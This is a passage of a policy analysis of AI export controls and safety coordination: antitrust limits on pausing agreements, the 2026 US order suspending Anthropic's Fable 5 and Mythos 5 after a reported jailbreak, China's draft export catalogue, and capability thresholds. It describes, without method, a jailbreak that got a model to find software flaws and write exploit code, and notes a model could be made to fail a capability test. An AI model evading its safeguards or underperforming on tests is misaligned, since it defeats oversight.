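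An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1986 it ruled against dentists in Indiana who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurance companies and said they were protecting their patients. An agreement between AI companies to withhold a dangerous model would resemble the dentists' agreement, although it would be meant to prevent far greater harm. No court has decided such a case, so companies cannot be sure how the law would treat them.

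The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a technique for detecting misuse probably leaves customers better off and does not stop any company from selling its product. A common testing standard is somewhat riskier, because large companies could design it to keep out small ones. An agreement to delay or withhold a model carries the most risk. European law prohibits similar agreements but exempts those that bring benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of those benefits, impose only necessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. A narrow safety agreement might qualify, but the companies would have to prove that it met every condition.

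*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that would test these limits. Whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. This goes well beyond the no-undercut rule because the other companies would have to stop, not just consult. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but single out competition law as a major obstacle. In one version, a regulator would order the pause, which avoids the problem.

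In a 2023 submission to the US government, *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, Anthropic asked for regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation existing law allows. Such guidance would reassure companies that already want to share information, but it would not bind a court or stop a customer from suing.

Congress has created narrow exemptions from competition law that could serve as models for AI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar law could cover warnings about people who misuse AI models, but not an agreement to withhold a model. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits for what they do under those agreements. Federal officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic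 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A similar arrangement for AI would let companies agree to delay a release under official supervision, and the government would decide when the danger justified the loss of competition.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

A company that pauses on its own needs no exemption, because it has made no agreement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

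Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on a competitor doing the same. In the two-supplier example, Anthropic is the supplier that refuses without knowing what the other will do. If its competitors keep going, it loses time and perhaps customers, while their models become dangerous as soon as they would have anyway. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

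That estimate measures the effect on the timing of dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic also hopes to make its own model safer. Six weeks of better security could be worthwhile if it prevents theft of the model's weights, even if no competitor changes its behavior.

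## The American export order on Claude Mythos and Fable

In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's four-month-old export control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Thirteen months later, it went further than the old rule by restricting hosted access to two Anthropic models.

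### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters that sent certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access to it, anywhere in the world and "until further notice".

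Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, an American form of the catch-all control in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

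A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Lutnick's order used the American rule on deemed exports to cover foreign persons in the United States too, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices needed a licence, as did a user in Beijing.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models on.

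### Whether using a model counts as an export

In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

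The department could argue that hosted access gives away the technology indirectly, because users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay points to a weakness in this argument. American rules do not treat giving object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it towards the source code.

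The regulation on military intelligence was also an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the order.

### What Amazon's researchers found

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a prompting method that gets past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

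The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency believed a user could remove Fable's safeguards.

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

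If Anthropic's tests are right, the demonstration gave users nothing they could not already get elsewhere. This only partly answers the government's concern, because a filter that lets a harmless request through may also let a dangerous one through, and the model behind the filter was far more capable than Kimi K2.7. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials said that the workaround had opened up the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denied this, and the government published no evidence for it.

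Officials were also worried about China. A few weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls because it believed a foreign company with access to Mythos had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear.

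### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Other officials complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. They had told the company that this release would be the first test of President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI.

A source at Anthropic described the day differently, saying that the government called at one o'clock, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. Anthropic had told officials about the release several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said the officials had not objected. The company denies that it refused to fix anything.

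Both sides agree that Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and did not withdraw the model when the government asked. They disagree about how much the government had explained by then, and about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem or only refused to shut the model down.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that developers could hardly release any new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. It still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

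### Was the order political?

In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the export order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

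The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that the order against Anthropic was not simply retaliation. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, yet the government restricted its next model within two weeks. The controls on Anthropic also ended fairly quickly once the company changed its filters. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, and some of the officials' explanations were about manners. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix". Personal relations therefore probably affected how harshly the government acted, even if the security concern was genuine.

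In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) thinks it is reasonable to suspect personal animosity, but that the argument for reform doesn't depend on that suspicion. He writes that even a sound technical case needs a procedure that does not take one company's word over another's.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

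| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Project Glasswing partners only |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for organisations in the annex |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Available to approved American organisations; talks continue about others |

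Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not measure how well Fable would resist other techniques. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the department needed to stop all foreign use while Anthropic improved them.

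Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same, but in June the companies and the government had no agreed way to determine whether they could.

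### OpenAI's limited release

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the model family that includes Sol. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

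OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but it had good reason to agree, because its main competitor had just lost two models overnight. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government agreed to a general release in early July and that OpenAI scheduled it for the 9th. The delay was about two weeks.

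### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and which criteria Anthropic had to meet to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for identifying an emerging technology.

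According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but the bureau can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. This explains why such letters usually go out without interagency review, but it does not fully answer the legislators' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the law on emerging technologies, which has its own process.

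Kessler would not confirm that Jassy's call had come first. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had assessed the risks itself. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Another Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

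### How allies reacted

The order cut off users in friendly countries without warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers abroad had no remedy under their contracts.

Politicians in several countries concluded that their nations depended too heavily on American companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control such infrastructure can unplug it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as also blaming overreliance on certain models.

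President Macron of France sought to regain access through a "trusted partners" arrangement, which he discussed on 17 June with other G7 leaders and with Amodei and Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Allies regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, along with everyone else. But the next day, Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that the administration was still keeping them from the most powerful models.

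The order also worked against the administration's own programme to promote American AI exports. Ball told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's willingness to withdraw the best models so abruptly had made that strategy irrelevant. A foreign bank or ministry that fears another shutdown can protect itself by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, which no government can switch off, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

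### The order beside a supplier regime

The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes exact thresholds, with dimensions given to the millimetre. In June 2026, the closest equivalent for AI models was an official's remark to Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A developer could not tell from this remark which test scores would put its next model at that level, or whether biological capabilities counted.

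No other government had agreed to refuse the same buyers. The United States could act alone because its companies were ahead, but a customer who lost Fable could still get a weaker model from Moonshot.

Catch-all controls normally apply to individual suspicious buyers, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign buyer. He explained how to apply for a licence but not what would persuade officials to grant one, and the models became available again through negotiation. The Australia Group's guidelines list factors that officials should weigh, though they too leave the decision to each government.

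The order's main advantage was speed. Lutnick acted the day after Amazon's warning, whereas the Australia Group's fastest recent changes took months to reach American law. A regime that needs consensus could not have acted overnight, so its members would probably still want a similar emergency power. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could follow such letters with a temporary public listing that gives the technical parameters of concern, so that other developers can tell whether the same concerns apply to their models.

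### A review framework with a secret threshold

The executive order of 2 June had already started a more regular process. It gave a group of agencies led by the NSA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision, in consultation with other officials, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

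Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House briefed large AI companies on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it made public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

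The process now has a threshold, someone to apply it and a time limit for reviews, none of which it had in June. But the threshold is classified, so developers can't check their own models against it, and other governments can't adopt it unless Washington shares it with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria.

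The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its biological knowledge would apparently not qualify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it also exempts open-weight models. The exemption makes little difference while open models are too weak to reach the threshold, but once one reaches it, its developer could publish the weights without any review.

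## China's draft export list for AI models

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries published their thresholds, unlike the White House, which had finished a review framework with a secret threshold eleven weeks earlier.

### How the catalogue works

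China issued its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export in 2001 and has revised it several times. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one (Ministry of Commerce, 2025). They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract. The catalogue mostly covers know-how, so a company can normally ship a solar panel abroad even if it may not sell the method for making it.

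The catalogue has a broader purpose than the supplier regimes' control lists. When the ministries revised it in July 2025, they removed an entry on traditional Chinese building techniques and added one on battery cathode materials, neither of which has much to do with weapons. China controls dual-use technologies through a separate export control system, according to the ministry's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025).

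### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu

Officials began preparing the AI entries in the first half of 2026, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a later Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, mentions these earlier talks.

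The officials considered simple licensing for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones, whether open or closed. They also wanted tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute.

Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, that officials kept adjusting the technical limits and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. State media have an obvious reason to describe the process as harmonious. Still, the October draft is milder than the July reports suggested, because it does not restrict most overseas access to the models.

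### What is already in force

The 40 entries are a proposal, on which the Ministry of Commerce (2026) accepted comments until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a close reading of the draft by a small AI website, found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The ministries opened the previous revision for comment in January 2025 and issued it that July. If this revision took as long, the new catalogue would appear around April 2027, and the draft's numbers could change before then.

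One duty took effect on the day of publication. Until the new catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it exports any technology in the draft, including exports it has started but not completed. Registration applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad
- comes under a foreign owner or controller
- receives a specific instruction from the ministry to register.

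The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. The company does not need to wait for officials to approve the export, because registration is not a licence.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the procedure. So far, the duty to register seems to give the government information without slowing releases much.

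### Three tests for a large model

The main entry on models restricts export of the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or is among the world's leading models. A note in the draft defines the leading models as the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, so the first test measures how much computing went into training. A common estimate multiplies a model's active parameters by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model that uses all 2 trillion of its parameters on every fragment would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion fragments. But developers often build large models so that only a small part is active at a time. With 50 billion active parameters, the same model would need about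 333 trillion fragments, many times more than developers have usually reported using, so it would meet the size test long before the training test.

The Biden administration used the same 10²⁶ figure in its short-lived export control on model weights. A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and distillation can reduce the amount further, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed it. Officials also have to rely on the developer's records, because nobody can precisely determine from a finished model how much computing was used to train it.

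The second test is the easiest to enforce because anyone with a model's file can count its parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It is also the easiest to avoid, since a developer can stop at 1.9 trillion. The test may soon cover many models. In July 2026 Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model in the world, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). By 11 August TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* put Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion.

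The ranking test covers strong models that are too small for the second test. Rong (2026) points out in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Because the test is relative, its threshold never needs updating, but a model's rank also depends on what other companies release. A small model that ranked eighth in October and fourteenth in January would need an export licence in October but not in January, although neither the model nor its usefulness to an attacker had changed. The draft also leaves room for argument over which evaluations count as mainstream, and an unreleased model has no public ranking.

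These tests identify models that are large, expensive or competitive. Those are often the dangerous models too, but none of the tests measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That is sensible for a list of valuable technology, but a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one overtakes it.

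The draft also has rules based on training data. It would ban exports of models that are offered as a service and were trained on China's "core data", the class that Chinese law treats as most sensitive for national security. Models trained on "important data", the next class down, would need an export licence. Both rules would apply regardless of a model's size or ability.

### Agents, malicious code and pathogens

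An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Rong lists three measures in the draft, any one of which would make an agent technology restricted:

- It can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 per cent success on the steps.
- It can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85 per cent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes.
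- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90 per cent of the time and succeeding 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

These numbers are less exact than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's limits in millimetres, because a success rate depends on the tasks tested. An agent that completes 90 per cent of the steps in booking a trip may complete far fewer in repairing a database. Without a standard set of tasks, two honest companies could classify the same agent differently. The limit is also lower than it sounds, because an agent with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, independently of the others, would complete all the steps of a 20-step task only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰).

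An agent that meets the performance limits moves from the restricted list to the banned one if its main use is in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other AI entries cover the design of advanced AI chips and the technology for linking more than 10,000 of them in a cluster.

Two entries deal directly with cyberattacks. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The different treatment partly reflects the difficulty the Wassenaar members had with intrusion software. Because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, a licence is useful in letting officials consider the buyer. Few buyers have a defensive reason to want software that keeps rewriting an attack to escape detection.

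A general-purpose model can do both jobs, and the ministry's spokesperson did not explain how the ban applies to such a model. If the ban covered every model that can write malicious code, China would have to stop exporting most good programming models. The spokesperson said that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable, so the ban probably targets systems built for attack.

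Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes five biomedical entries, including a ban on exporting technology for genetically modifying disease-causing microorganisms or strengthening their traits through directed serial passage. Directed serial passage means growing the microorganisms repeatedly under conditions that favour the desired trait. This ban is close to the Australia Group's concerns. The other entries cover processes for making cell and gene therapies and drugs based on short pieces of RNA, and methods for finding new targets for such treatments. The ban on the manufacturing processes covers only selling ownership abroad, so companies could still license them to foreign firms.

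As the ministry describes them, none of the five covers an AI model that gives biological advice. Such a model would need a licence only if it met one of the general tests, so a small specialised model trained on viral genomes could fall outside the list.

### Kimi K3 and a model not yet released

Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold by 0.8 trillion parameters. But Moonshot uploaded its weights on 27 July, and the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot therefore needs no licence for those weights, and anyone abroad can keep downloading them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which Rong also puts above 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt because Baidu has kept it closed.

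If Moonshot trained a successor with 3 trillion parameters, it would have to register under the temporary rule before releasing the weights. Once the catalogue is in force, it would need a licence, but the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry's spokesperson said such models could be exported almost immediately upon filing, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). After publication, the model would be in the public domain and no longer subject to the control.

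The treatment of a restricted model depends on how the company supplies it:

| Way of supplying the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| A lightweight version running on the user's device | No licence |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Running it in the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
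| Installing it at a foreign customer's site | Ordinary licence |

This order is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers. Moonshot would face more scrutiny for installing a closed model at one identifiable foreign bank than for releasing it to everyone in the world. Officials could still learn about a release from the filing shortly beforehand and perhaps persuade the company to wait, but the word "automatic" suggests that they would not normally refuse.

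### Why hosted access stays outside

According to the spokesperson, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. With hosted access, the weights stay with the company, so the ministry does not count it as an export of the model. The American order of June took the opposite approach to hosted access.

The Chinese rule is easier to follow because developers do not have to check every user's nationality. It also protects a source of income. Zhipu executive Li Zixuan said in 2025 that a company can become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from hosted access and other partnerships.

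Hosted access still lets a foreign customer use the dangerous ability and collect outputs for distillation. Officials knew about the distillation problem, since they had discussed penalties for it in the summer. The draft leaves each company to prevent misuse by foreign users through its own filters and monitoring.

### China's debate over publishing weights

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why the government has been reluctant to restrict open releases. China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets domestic chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also wins users in developing countries and allows Chinese ministries and banks to run models offline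 without depending on a foreign company.

Chinese scholars have objected that nobody can withdraw published weights or track where they go. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file a notice for basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish models central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

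A senior Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest ones at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. This is only partly reassuring, because Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of a couple of rented high-end servers. A small group could not serve millions of users that way, but it would not need to serve that many to be a threat. Chinese companies disagree about publishing their models, and ByteDance keeps its main ones closed.

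The October draft gives open releases, even of frontier models, something like the lightest of Chen's three levels. It contains no general rule like Huang's, which is based on the harm a model's weights could do. Officials could tighten the policy later, though, by ending automatic approval in the filing system and refusing some applications.

### Security, industry and the American example

The ministry presents the draft as a security measure, warning that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure. The bans on technology for generating such code and on pathogen modification fit this explanation well. The rules on sensitive training data also fit if the worry is that a model might reveal state secrets.

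The entry on large models looks more like protection for industry than a safeguard against misuse. It does little to stop a foreign attacker, who can open an account or download published weights, but it makes it harder for a foreign company to acquire an unpublished Chinese model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, who says that updating the catalogue can keep advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. Twelve of the 40 entries are about solar power, an industry that Chinese firms dominate. Solar technology does have uses in spaceflight and defence, as the ministry argues, but a production line making 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year is unlikely to be a weapons concern.

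Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became popular in 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the American company Meta announced plans to buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. The new requirement to register a change to foreign control would give officials earlier notice of a similar sale.

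The draft may also be a response to American controls. The technology analyst Lian Jye Su sees it as a response to Western countries' own requirements for control over key technologies (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The ministry denies that the draft targets any country and calls the revision routine. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts it with American rules that treat countries differently, but the draft itself promises easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July.

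American policy probably influenced the draft's choice of tools more than its choice of target. The shared figure of 10²⁶ suggests some influence, and the June order showed Chinese officials that a government could restrict a finished model as well as the chips used to train it. The draft would be very mild retaliation, since American companies could still use Chinese models through hosted access and download the open ones.

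## Whether model capabilities can be put on a control list

Nuclear suppliers define many items by their dimensions, the Australia Group lists pathogens by name, and China's draft defines large models partly by size and rank. A useful control-list entry lets an exporter tell before shipping whether an item is covered, is hard to evade, and still makes sense a few years later. The table applies these three tests to the kinds of threshold that governments and companies have used or proposed.

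| What the entry specifies | Measuring it before export | Getting around it | Keeping it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical property, such as a tube's width | Easy | Buy just below the limit, or improve the item later | Designs change slowly |
| A named pathogen or chemical | Easy, by laboratory analysis | Use an unlisted relative, or make the chemical at home | Needs a new entry for each new agent |
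| What software does | Possible, but experts disagree about borderline products | Sell it as a testing tool, or keep it on a server | The wording lasts if it is precise |
| Training compute | Only from the developer's records | Distil a stronger model | Goes out of date quickly |
| Number of parameters | Easy | Stop just below the limit | Goes out of date quickly |
| Rank among models | Only after public tests | Stay out of the rankings | Updates itself, but depends on rivals' releases |
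| Ability in a test | Possible, if someone runs the test properly | Make the model fail or refuse | Needs new tasks as models improve or the old ones leak |

Width is a good way to identify centrifuge tubes on a control list because a rotor needs a certain width, so a seller who changes the width also changes what the tube can do. A model's training compute, size and rank are not tied to its danger in this way. Governments still favor compute as a measure because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity and are hard to hide completely. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

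*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that no government has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Cloud companies' billing records help, and software that classifies data-centre workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work. Tamper-resistant counters on chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, enough to go from the European figure of 10²⁵ to the 10²⁶ in the American and Chinese rules.

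The effect of a compute limit also depends on which operations it counts. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the withdrawn American entry counted later training such as fine-tuning, so a developer could not stop just short of the limit and then continue training under another name. It did not count collecting and preparing training data. The operations that a stronger model used to generate that data therefore arguably fell outside the limit, which would have let developers use distillation to get around it.

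### "Specially designed" and "required"

Some AI models may already need an export licence under rules that governments wrote for ordinary software and know-how. Control lists usually cover the software and technology that go with a listed item. Software is controlled if the list names it, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology, meaning specific information such as blueprints, formulae or instructions, is controlled only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the performance that put the item on the list. According to SIPRI, a trained model could count as either, and governments differ in how strictly they apply the tests.

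If a company trains a model on engineering data so that it can design rotors for gas centrifuges, the model is specially designed for developing a listed item, and exporting it would probably require a licence. A general-purpose model might give an engineer the same help, but it can escape control because its developer built it to do many other things, such as write code, translate letters and answer questions about nearly everything. It is not specially designed for centrifuges, and it would be hard to argue that its weights are "required" for them.

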